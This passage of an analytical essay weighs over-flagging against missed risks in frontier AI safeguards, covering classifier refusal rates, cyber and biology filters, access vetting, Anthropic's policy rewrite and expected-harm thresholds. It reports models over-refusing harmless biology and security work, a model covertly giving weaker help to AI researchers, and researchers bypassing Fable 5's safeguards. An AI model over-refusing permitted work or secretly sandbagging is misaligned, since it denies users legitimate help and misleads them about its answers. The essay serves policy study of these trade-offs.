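| Cheap probe first, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

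Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1 per cent for Opus 4 traffic. That fits the table, since 3.5 per cent of the original 23.7 per cent is about 0.8 per cent. A company that spends $1 billion a year on answering users would have paid an extra $237 million for the old filters, compared with about $10 million for the new ones.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05, that Anthropic reports. The two numbers measure different things. The older one is an increase in refusals measured on conversations, for a filter with different rules, and the newer one is the share of single requests refused. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a system of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073 per cent. Compared with that figure, the drop is about a third, and two intermediate systems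 refused even less than the final one. The final system's main gains are lower cost and, probably, greater resistance to attack, although the resistance figures in the last column rest on a single serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts.

Anthropic describes 0.05 per cent as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, including any refused correctly. Mistaken refusals therefore make up at most 0.05 per cent of all queries. If the filter handled ten million queries a day, it would block at most 5,000 harmless ones.

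### An average hides who gets blocked

Those 5,000 mistakes matter because they don't fall evenly on everyone. Suppose one in a hundred of the ten million requests is about biology or chemistry, and all the mistakes fall on those 100,000 requests. The overall error rate is still 0.05 per cent, but it is 5 per cent for requests about biology or chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues found that mistaken refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. Their filters wrongly blocked 26 per cent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A filter that rarely disrupts ordinary use could therefore block about a quarter of a chemist's harder questions.

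A test from outside the company shows how much models can differ. In *BioFirewall* (2026), researchers asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences, some of them toxins and some harmless. Screening is defensive work, but the models often refused to do it:

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
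| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Haiku 4.5 refused almost no harmless sequences, but only because it refused so little that every toxin got through. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences, which suggests that most of Sonnet 5's mistaken refusals were avoidable. Some of the refusals may come from the models' training rather than a filter, but the effect on a biologist who needs the work done is the same.

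### Rerouting at OpenAI

A developer can pass a request to a weaker model instead of blocking it. After OpenAI flagged GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it sent traffic that looked like high-risk hacking to GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. It acknowledged that legitimate activity, even activity unrelated to security, might occasionally be flagged, but did not say how many people were affected.

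OpenAI's early checks applied to accounts more than to single requests, which makes each mistake more disruptive. If a developer sends 200 requests a day and one looks like an attack, a request-level check downgrades only that answer, while an account-level check could downgrade all 200 every day until the developer verifies their identity. OpenAI said it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases.

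At first, many users also got no notice of the rerouting. In *Ask HN*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, a paying customer said that Codex suddenly became slower and felt different on 12 February. The customer turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. Other users attributed some of the rerouting to a bug that had flagged accounts by mistake. OpenAI was adding notices to its products at the time.

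A user who doesn't know about a downgrade can't appeal against it or take the question elsewhere, and may trust a poor answer. Anthropic faced this objection in June 2026 over a different safeguard. It had disclosed in the system card for Fable 5 that the model would, without telling the user, give less effective help with developing frontier language models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic promised to make the limits visible but did not drop them.

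OpenAI's current safeguards delay users as well as withhold answers. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily limit a customer's access to its cyber models while it reviews suspicious activity. For some requests about security or biology, OpenAI warns of additional checks that take longer and offers a faster model that may be less capable.

### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

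Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with much stronger safeguards so that the general public can use it. Its filters on hacking have drawn the loudest complaints so far. They are the same kind of safeguard that a flag leads to, though not strictly the result of one, because Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

Security researchers objected within a day. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force complained that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Matt Suiche, a security veteran at a start-up, told the news site TechCrunch that asking for secure code was enough to get downgraded to Claude Opus 4.8. He suspected that the filter reacted to keywords, but AIChief also quotes him as calling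 the problem understandable at such an early stage. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), published in The Register, reported that Fable was refusing customers' harmless questions.

Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad, which it had expected. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The only available figure for how often the safeguards trigger is second-hand. Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, wrote at the launch that they would trigger in under 5 per cent of sessions. That figure includes justified blocks, and a session can contain many requests, so it can't be compared with the 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5.

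After the complaints, Anthropic published a list of what the hacking filters are supposed to do:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, smuggling out stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
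| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

By this list, Suiche's example was a plain error, and Palmiotti's blog post probably was too. Anthropic can reduce such errors by training a better classifier. Greater accuracy won't help penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Anthropic intends the filter to block their requests, so only a way to prove who they are will help them.

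### Nineteen days without the model

On 12 June, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone and did not restore general access until 1 July.

Anthropic reports that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every model the company tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it described the models and the test in enough detail for others to check its claim. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless requests in routine coding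 and debugging.

If Anthropic's account of the flaws is right, the new classifier did little to make anyone safer, because an attacker could get the same help from an older model. The government did agree to let the model back on the market because of the classifier, but it also interrupted programmers more often.

### Biology, almost entirely blocked

Anthropic was stricter still with biology, and admits in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It then rewrote the filter's rules with help from outside experts and retrained the filter. In its tests, the update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. People can now use Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or understand their symptoms.

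If the mix of requests stayed the same, Anthropic now thinks it safe to answer roughly 85 per cent of the biology requests it turned away for most of Fable 5's first two months. Even after the update, Anthropic says the model isn't usable for professional biology or drug development, because it still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Anthropic defends the broad filter by saying that a narrower one would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Programmers were clearly better off with the broad filter than with a delay, and biologists were no worse off, since they could still use the older models. The defence is weaker if the broad filter is compared with building the narrower one before the model was finished, since Anthropic had already been running biology filters on its products for a year.

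### Scientists whose intentions nobody can establish

To count mistaken blocks, someone must be able to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 described about 35 research efforts of concern within 30 days, by working scientists whose intent the company could not establish. Anthropic therefore doesn't know whether blocking any one of them would be a mistake.

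The work itself often doesn't show whether someone means harm. Anthropic mentions captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone looking for a poison might ask some of the same questions as those scientists.

At the rate that produced these 35, there would be 420 such cases a year. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 1 per cent chance of being part of a weapons effort. About four would then be dangerous, and blocking them all would disrupt some 416 legitimate projects. Each case is a whole project rather than a stray question about sarin, so a wrongful block or a missed threat would do far more harm than it would with a typical request. A better classifier can't do much here, because the text of the requests doesn't contain the information needed to tell the four from the 416.

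### Access for people who can prove who they are

Developers mainly respond by checking the person as well as the request. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, individuals can verify their identity online and companies can apply on behalf of whole teams. OpenAI also has an invitation-only tier for security researchers who need more capable or more permissive models.

Under the safeguards introduced with Opus 4, Anthropic exempts organisations from some of the filter's blocks if it has an established relationship with them. It checks that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its usage policy, and continues to monitor them. It has since added a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

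These programmes suit a hospital or a large security firm. They are likely to leave out students, independent researchers and new companies, who may do the same work but have no institution to vouch for them. Only applicants who have already been customers can have a good record with Anthropic. OpenAI concedes that its programme may not suit everyone, and gives this as one reason for moving to request-level checks. Nationality can matter too. When Anthropic began restoring access to Mythos 5 in late June, a set of US organisations got it back first, while the company was still negotiating with the government over foreign partners.

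Vetting also checks users' identity, not their intent. The scientists in the misuse report had real research jobs, so many of them might well have passed. An access programme would then have allowed requests that were blocked, with the users' intent still uncertain. Such a programme can still be worth having, because verified users have more to lose and are easier to investigate afterwards.

### How much of this is waste?

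If a flag is mistaken, every block that follows from it is unnecessary, including blocks on people who meant harm, because the model couldn't have helped them much. If the flag is correct, only the blocks on harmless requests are unnecessary. Nobody knows whether Opus 4 needed its safeguards, so nobody can say how many of its blocks were unnecessary. Some of the burdens on developers and users are still much easier to defend than others.

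The security work prompted by flagging Opus 4 is the easiest to justify. It will still be useful after that model is retired, and the developer would have needed it soon even if Opus 4 was harmless.

Anthropic makes a similar case for the filters, saying it wanted to practise running them before it needed them. This has some support, since the computing overhead fell from 23.7 per cent to about 1 per cent within a year, and the newer system protects models that are more likely to be dangerous. But the first filters date from before the flag, and Cunningham and colleagues used a shadow deployment to measure refusals on real traffic without blocking anyone. A developer can get much of its practice that way, but it can't learn how attackers adapt to a live filter or how to handle complaints and exemptions.

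The practice a developer gains is also a weaker justification for flagging its tenth model than its first. Anthropic had a year of experience with biology filters when it launched Fable 5, and it still turned away far more biologists than it later thought necessary. The harm to those researchers is the hardest to defend, because they can't recover the lost time, they gain nothing from the developer's practice until the filter improves, and most of them never posed a risk.

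## Is it better to flag too many models than too few?

Flagging too many models is probably the safer mistake when a flag leads to filters and better security. The case for over-flagging is much weaker when a flag would force a developer to stop work, because the developer has a strong reason not to find the danger.

### Why a miss may be worse

A developer can, at least in principle, lift a mistaken flag, and most of the users it delayed will have lost only some time. A missed risk could lead to thousands of deaths. Weighing each error by the harm it could do can therefore justify flagging models that are probably harmless.

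In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer compare AI with cars, which companies mass-produced for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Many people died as a result, but each crash could kill only a limited number of people, so society could learn from its mistakes. They think the worst AI catastrophe could leave nobody alive to learn from it.

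A developer may also be unable to correct a miss after noticing it. The company can quickly withdraw a model that people use through its servers, but it can't get back copies of weights it has published. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore recommend stricter thresholds for models whose weights a developer plans to publish, for example halfway to the level of a human expert. They don't think safeguards can replace such a margin, because users can get around them or remove them with further training.

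Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. Collman and colleagues stress that a test result is a lower bound, since someone may later get more out of the model than the testers did. For example, prompting models to reason step by step revealed abilities that researchers had thought the models lacked.

Developers are also more likely to notice a mistaken flag than a missed danger. OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company investigate a positive result further and overrule it, but Collman and colleagues found that it had no way to detect a missed danger. A developer that rechecks only its positive results will correct some of its mistaken flags but none of its misses.

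### How wide a margin?

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend that developers act well before a risk becomes intolerable. They suggest setting the threshold at a "substantial" increase in risk, which they define as anything more than detectable, to leave a margin before the increase becomes severe.

They also describe two ways to read an uplift trial. Testers can ask whether the average result is below the threshold, or whether the top of the confidence interval is. In Anthropic's planning trial, where the line was 70 per cent, the choice decides the outcome for Claude Opus 4:

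| Model | Average score | Top of the range | Decision by average | Decision by top of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 76% | Clear | Flag |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 53% | Clear | Clear |

Anthropic's decisions match the stricter reading, under which uncertainty alone can cause a model to be flagged. A bigger trial can therefore sometimes remove the flag. If Opus 4's average had stayed at 63 per cent, removing the flag would have required cutting the margin of error from 13 points to less than 7. That would take about three and a half times as many participants, because the margin shrinks with the square root of their number.

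Raman and colleagues recommend this kind of follow-up when the interval overlaps the threshold, but Anthropic no longer runs uplift trials on its leading models.

### Dangers that nobody listed

Collman and colleagues wrote their critique for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI, though the views in it are those of the individual authors. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

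Their main complaint is that the companies don't account for the chance that their own process fails. A developer might not think of a dangerous ability, might think of it but not detect it, or might detect it but build safeguards that don't hold. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the developer has a 95 per cent chance of thinking of the danger, then a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, and then a 90 per cent chance of containing it. The chance that all three steps succeed is about 77 per cent.

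None of the five frameworks described a process for estimating such numbers. Collman and colleagues want developers to publish them, along with the rates of false positives and false negatives they expect and the trade-off they would accept. They admit that many of the figures would be guesses. But outsiders could at least see and dispute them, and could check whether a developer's flags fit the trade-off it claims to accept.

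Flagging more models under the existing criteria would not solve this problem. Abilities tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may also have crossed an unlisted one. Safeguards against the listed danger may not cover the unlisted danger, as the intrusion by Mythos 5 showed.

The authors believe that frontier research is very likely to cause a disaster on the scale of extinction, and they want developers to stop when the total risk is too high. They say, correctly, that readers can see the gaps in the frameworks without sharing that belief. But how much a company should give up to close those gaps does depend on that belief. Someone who thinks such a disaster very unlikely could accept the whole critique and still not want a pause.

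### How strong is the evidence on biology?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-developed case against broad flags in biology. It reviews research up to late 2024 and concludes that this research did not support the popular fears that were shaping policy.

Four studies tested whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. One involved about a dozen students and had no comparison group using only the internet. Neither a RAND Corporation trial with 45 participants nor OpenAI's GPT-4 trial found a statistically significant advantage over using the internet alone. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not say how many people took part. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, was involved in three of the four studies. Deloitte bought Gryphon in 2024 and later graded the plans in the Opus 4 trial.

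Peppin and colleagues' more important objection is that getting information is only an early step in an attack. An attacker also has to make a live organism, grow and test it, and release it. They knew of no experiment linking better information from a chatbot to success at those later stages. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

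That last figure can also support caution. If AI gave the same ability to one person in 100,000, a world of 8 billion people would have 80,000 more who could do it, nearly four times as many as before. Much of the current protection comes from how few people have the ability, and a model that really helped novices would weaken that protection.

Small trials that find no significant effect are also weak evidence of no effect. Since the review, researchers have found large gains for novices on computer-based biology tasks, but the trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory found no clear benefit. Later evidence therefore supports the warning about the gap between information and laboratory work more than the finding that chatbots add little to what people can find on the internet.

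Several of the reviewers worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, which would bear some of the cost of stricter rules, but others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute. They treat the danger as a future risk and write that dismissing it would be irresponsible. They want policymakers to pay more attention to models built for biology, so following their advice would move some flags from general-purpose models to specialised ones.

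A reader can accept most of this review and still accept the flag on Opus 4, since Anthropic claimed only that it could not rule the danger out. Ho and Berg reach a similar conclusion, that the evidence of danger was weak but the precaution was largely justified.

### How flags can make people less safe

A mistaken flag can do more than commercial harm. If a filter blocks a company's security tester, the company may never learn about a flaw that an attacker then finds with an older or freely downloadable model. For hacking, C_mistake in the cost rule should include the harm from such attacks. Blocking biologists may also delay their work on treatments or defences against disease.

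Broad criteria can also favour large companies. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's staff had to build biology filters into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap, handle customers' complaints, rule on exemption requests, and make sure that partners selling the models ran the same filters. Much of that work is the same for a company of any size. If it cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, it would use up 0.5 per cent of a $10 billion revenue but half of a $100 million one.

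A flag can also draw effort away from better safety work. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy and writes in a personal capacity, worries that this happened in the company's security programme. Preparing for the Opus 4 safeguards led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its computers. He thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but that the company may have neglected many small, dull improvements that protect against a wider range of threats.

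He is more positive about the filters. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without pressure from its policy, although he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. In his experience, a requirement works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

### Do people stop listening?

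Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, collected alarms from 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. They checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89 per cent were false.

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87 per cent in intensive care and 99 per cent on the ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these non-actionable alarms a nurse had faced in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Fatigue could explain this, but so could workload, since nurses with sicker patients may hear more alarms and also be busier.

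These results probably apply best to people who review alerts from request filters or from systems that monitor AI agents. Like nurses, they see many alerts and can often tell quickly that one is false. If a filter blocks thousands of harmless requests for each dangerous one, its reviewers will come to expect false alerts.

Decisions to flag a whole model are very different. Anthropic and OpenAI made the twelve best-documented ones over about 17 months. Senior staff had time to consider each one, and nobody has since shown that any was mistaken. Flags that infrequent are unlikely to have made anyone stop paying attention, so the hospital studies give little reason to expect executives or governments to ignore the next one.

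Governments and the public could also lose trust because they misunderstand what a flag means. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025), Newman, Raman and colleagues call the safeguards that developers had begun to add an implicit admission that the risks are "real, imminent". But for Opus 4, Anthropic had admitted only that it couldn't rule the risk out. If people take a precautionary flag as a finding of danger, a few years without a catastrophe will make the flag look wrong.

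Karnofsky expects a similar reaction to a pause. He thinks models may stay for a long time in a "grey zone", where a company cannot show whether the risk is low or high. He predicts that if one company stopped development in that zone, most people would see it as crying wolf. His forecast is weak evidence about ordinary flags, because he opposes promising pauses in advance and because ordinary flags let development continue.

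### What Anthropic said about its 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is the clearest case of a developer loosening a burdensome commitment. Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement of 24 February 2026.

One problem was that Anthropic's thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it added safeguards while still unsure whether its models had crossed, which left it with a weak case for others to follow. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels alone. As an example of the latter, it cited a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

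Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also gave competition as a reason, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI describes Anthropic's main justification as the risk that less careful companies could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down and others didn't.

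Anthropic said it had put the Opus 4 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", and it kept them. It did not say that it had flagged too many models. The rewrite therefore doesn't show that precautionary flags exhausted the company's willingness to act on them. Anthropic wanted to avoid the burden of future flags at higher levels, which could have required a pause.

### What the critics concluded

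thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic was never going to keep the promise and gives it credit for admitting this early. But he argues that it broke commitments on which people had relied, and that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. He expects the change to make other companies less willing to accept costs for safety. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied to similar complaints that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

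The written policy partly supports each side. Anthropic could always revise it, and version 2 let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But that exception applied when a competitor had passed the threshold first or was about to. As thezvi points out, Anthropic is now prepared to reach a threshold first.

Some commenters went further and pointed to the money Anthropic's leaders stand to make when the company goes public. That gives the leaders a motive, but it isn't evidence of why they changed the policy. The timing is also ambiguous. Anthropic dropped its lower threshold for AI research just as it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed it, but Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the wider rewrite for about a year.

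GovAI's reviewers disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### When finding danger is expensive

A flag mostly burdens the developer, while the harm from a miss may fall mainly on other people. Suppose a miss does 99 units of harm, and a mistaken flag does 1 unit if it leads to filters and 10 if it leads to a pause. Suppose also that the developer counts only a tenth of the harm from a miss. The table uses the cost rule to give the chance of danger above which the developer would flag a model.

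| What a flag leads to | Cut-off if the developer counts all the harm | Cut-off if it counts a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and better security | 1% | 9% |
| A pause | 9% | 50% |

A developer that counts only a tenth of the harm would flag a model with a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous if a flag meant filters, but not if it meant a pause. The developer also bears the burden of these measures when a flag is correct, which raises its real cut-offs further. It can avoid a flag without lying, by putting less effort into drawing out the model's abilities, giving itself the benefit of the doubt on an unclear result, or rewriting the threshold.

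Karnofsky reports feeling this pressure at Anthropic. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached them would have required a pause or slowdown. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is valuable because he saw the process from the inside, but it also supports the policy change he wanted.

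The pattern of flags fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Anthropic readily gave precautionary flags that led to filters, and cleared every model it assessed at the higher weapons level, but that may be because no model had reached that level. OpenAI's decision on Astra is a partial counterexample, since the company placed the model at its highest level despite the restrictions that followed. But OpenAI could still release Astra, so the flag burdened the company much less than a long pause would have.

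Karnofsky expected Anthropic to find it easier to be honest about risk once a bad assessment no longer forced it to stop. Anthropic's open doubts about clearing Mythos 5 at the higher weapons level are consistent with this. Its decision to raise two risk ratings in August is weaker evidence, because it had little choice after embarrassing discoveries about its own monitoring and filters.

Anthropic kept changing its thresholds after it dropped the promise to pause, in May and again in July. Either it had other reasons, or declaring a model dangerous still had some other downside for the company. Collman and colleagues would expect the latter. They argue that an honest estimate of the total risk would discourage investors and lead policymakers to ask whether frontier AI companies should exist at all, and a company can't remove that incentive to understate the risk by rewriting its own policy.

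## What would reduce mistaken flags without missing more risks?

Developers can reduce both mistaken flags and missed risks by getting better evidence about a model or by matching safeguards to the level of concern. Redefining danger, either by estimating expected harm or by comparing a model with its competitors, is riskier because it can easily reduce one error while increasing the other.

### Tests hard enough to convince a sceptic

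Following a cheap screen with a more accurate test removes most mistaken flags, but in biology nobody has a follow-up test that settles whether a model is dangerous. Evaluators have mostly started with easy tests and moved to harder ones, and whenever models pass one, a sceptic can still object that a novice couldn't use the advice. Models could eventually match experts on every available test, and decision-makers could still find the evidence too weak to justify costly measures.

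The alternative is to work out what result would convince a sceptic and design a test around it. For biological weapons, this might be a trial in which untrained people try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have help from an AI model, and the rest would have only the internet. Each would get $50,000, three months and the kind of laboratory someone could set up in a garage. They would have to find a suitable procedure and buy the equipment themselves, and would win a large prize if they succeeded. To keep the trial safe, the organisers could use a defective virus and leave the most dangerous steps to a trusted team.

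If far more people succeeded with AI than without it, few critics could call a flag on that model mistaken. If both groups often succeeded, that would be alarming, but safeguards on the model would do little about it.

The cost depends heavily on how many people succeed. In the 2026 laboratory trial with 153 novices, roughly 5 per cent completed the core tasks. At that rate, a trial would need about 870 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, and would cost $43.5 million at $50,000 each. If the extra time and the prize raised the internet group's success rate to 25 per cent, about 116 participants would be enough, and the trial would cost $5.8 million.

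A trial with complete beginners may also test the wrong level of skill. Basic laboratory skills are not rare, and an attacker could pay someone to teach them. A model that doesn't help beginners might still help people who have spent a month in a laboratory, so evaluators would need participants at several levels of skill. They would also have to agree in advance what success rate is alarming, such as 5 per cent or 50 per cent.

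Delay is the more serious problem, because a developer that waited for such a trial before flagging anything would leave dangerous models without safeguards until it finished. A hard test reduces mistaken flags without missing more risks only if developers first apply temporary safeguards based on easier tests, then use the hard test to decide whether to keep them.

The trial with 153 novices is the closest published example, though its participants worked on separate tasks in a laboratory provided for them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also mentions early work on laboratory trials for models more capable than Beam, the company's first model.

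### Thresholds based on expected harm

Koessler and colleagues suggest first deciding how much danger is too much, which harder tests do not settle. A regulator or company sets a limit on how likely a given harm may become, and analysts then model how an AI system could lead to that harm. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit. The same analysis helps identify safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

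Setting a limit on a model's estimated risk could prevent flags on models that have an alarming ability but add little harm. Koessler and colleagues also argue that it would help developers avoid committing to safety measures too early, and make it harder to adjust the acceptable level of risk to suit a result. But it would also give developers a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore want the estimates to inform decisions without determining them.

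Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to do the calculation. They want a minimum standard that outsiders could check at every company, while leaving each company free to be stricter. For each kind of attack, they calculate:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm a model adds is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, summed over all kinds of attack. This total is then multiplied by a factor for how openly the developer releases the model.

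Their cyber example uses a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. One kind of attack is ransomware against large companies. Without AI, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50 per cent success rate and $4 million of harm per success, which makes $100 billion. They assume the model leads to 10 per cent more attempts and that 60 per cent of these succeed:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

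All 5,000 attempts are additional, so there is nothing to subtract. The 60 per cent comes from a later evaluation than the one described earlier. In it, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network in six of ten attempts.

This calculation assumes that attackers who would have acted anyway gain nothing from the model. If their success rate also rose to 60 per cent, the added harm would be $32 billion (55,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, minus the original $100 billion).

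Over all ten kinds of attack, Anterola and colleagues get $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model. The total changes greatly with the form of release:

| Who can use the model | Release factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
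| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with $1 billion, the property damage figure in California's SB 53. To get below that figure, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access. By their estimates, vetting users achieves this, but it works much less well against the most capable attackers. It cuts exposure to 0.1 per cent for low-skilled criminals but only to 9 per cent for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

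The authors chose these illustrative inputs so that the harm without AI adds up to an outside estimate of $500 billion a year, though the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They warn against using the values for release decisions without independent validation. They also leave out any benefit to defenders. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from the less sophisticated attacks, the total for public access would fall to $30.7 billion.

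On these numbers, a $1 billion limit would do little to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Less sophisticated crimes, such as phishing and common malware, account for $49.9 billion of the $67.9 billion total, and attacks on large companies account for the rest. If a weaker model would help with the simpler crimes about as much, which is uncertain, a developer that adopted the limit would flag almost any model it offered to the public. The comparison is also loose, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, because the law's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while their totals add up a year of mostly small ones.

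### A common trigger for hacking

The trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose for hacking doesn't depend on the dollar figures. It has several levels, and a model reaches the lowest one when it completes the institute's whole 32-step attack within a budget of 100 million tokens. Higher levels would cover finding software flaws without human help and breaking into well-defended targets. The lowest level would have changed the treatment of some recent models:

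| Model | Complete attacks | Common trigger | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 of 10 | Not reached | Flagged it as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not reached | No cyber flag |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Reached | Flagged it as High |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | Reached | No cyber flag, but limited access |

The trigger would have made up for Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold. It would not have required OpenAI to flag GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI could still have done so because the trigger is only a minimum.

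Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the matter. But with the kind of interval they chose, a single success in ten attempts still meets the requirement, because it puts the lower end at about 0.25 per cent. If the lower end had to be above 5 per cent, a model would need at least three successes in ten attempts. Mythos Preview would meet that standard, but GPT-5.5 would not.

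Test results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in a hundred. Anterola and colleagues propose fixing the number of attempts and the token budget in advance. Models do better with larger token budgets, and the results show no sign of levelling off, so a model that stays below the trigger in testing might still succeed for an attacker who uses more tokens.

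Outsiders can already run this test, but no authority enforces a common trigger. California can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, but not one that fails to meet a standard shared across companies.

### Biology and automated research

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence on biological attacks to set a number. Analysts can use records of cybercrime to correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how many people try them, how often they succeed or how much harm they do.

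One way to estimate the risk of an attack is to divide it into stages and multiply the chances of success at each stage. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a novice has a 50 per cent chance of getting the information right and a 0.1 per cent chance of completing the physical work. The overall chance is 0.05 per cent. A model that provides perfect information doubles it to 0.1 per cent, an increase of only 0.05 percentage points. Someone who sets the threshold as a ratio would flag this model, but someone who sets it in percentage points might not.

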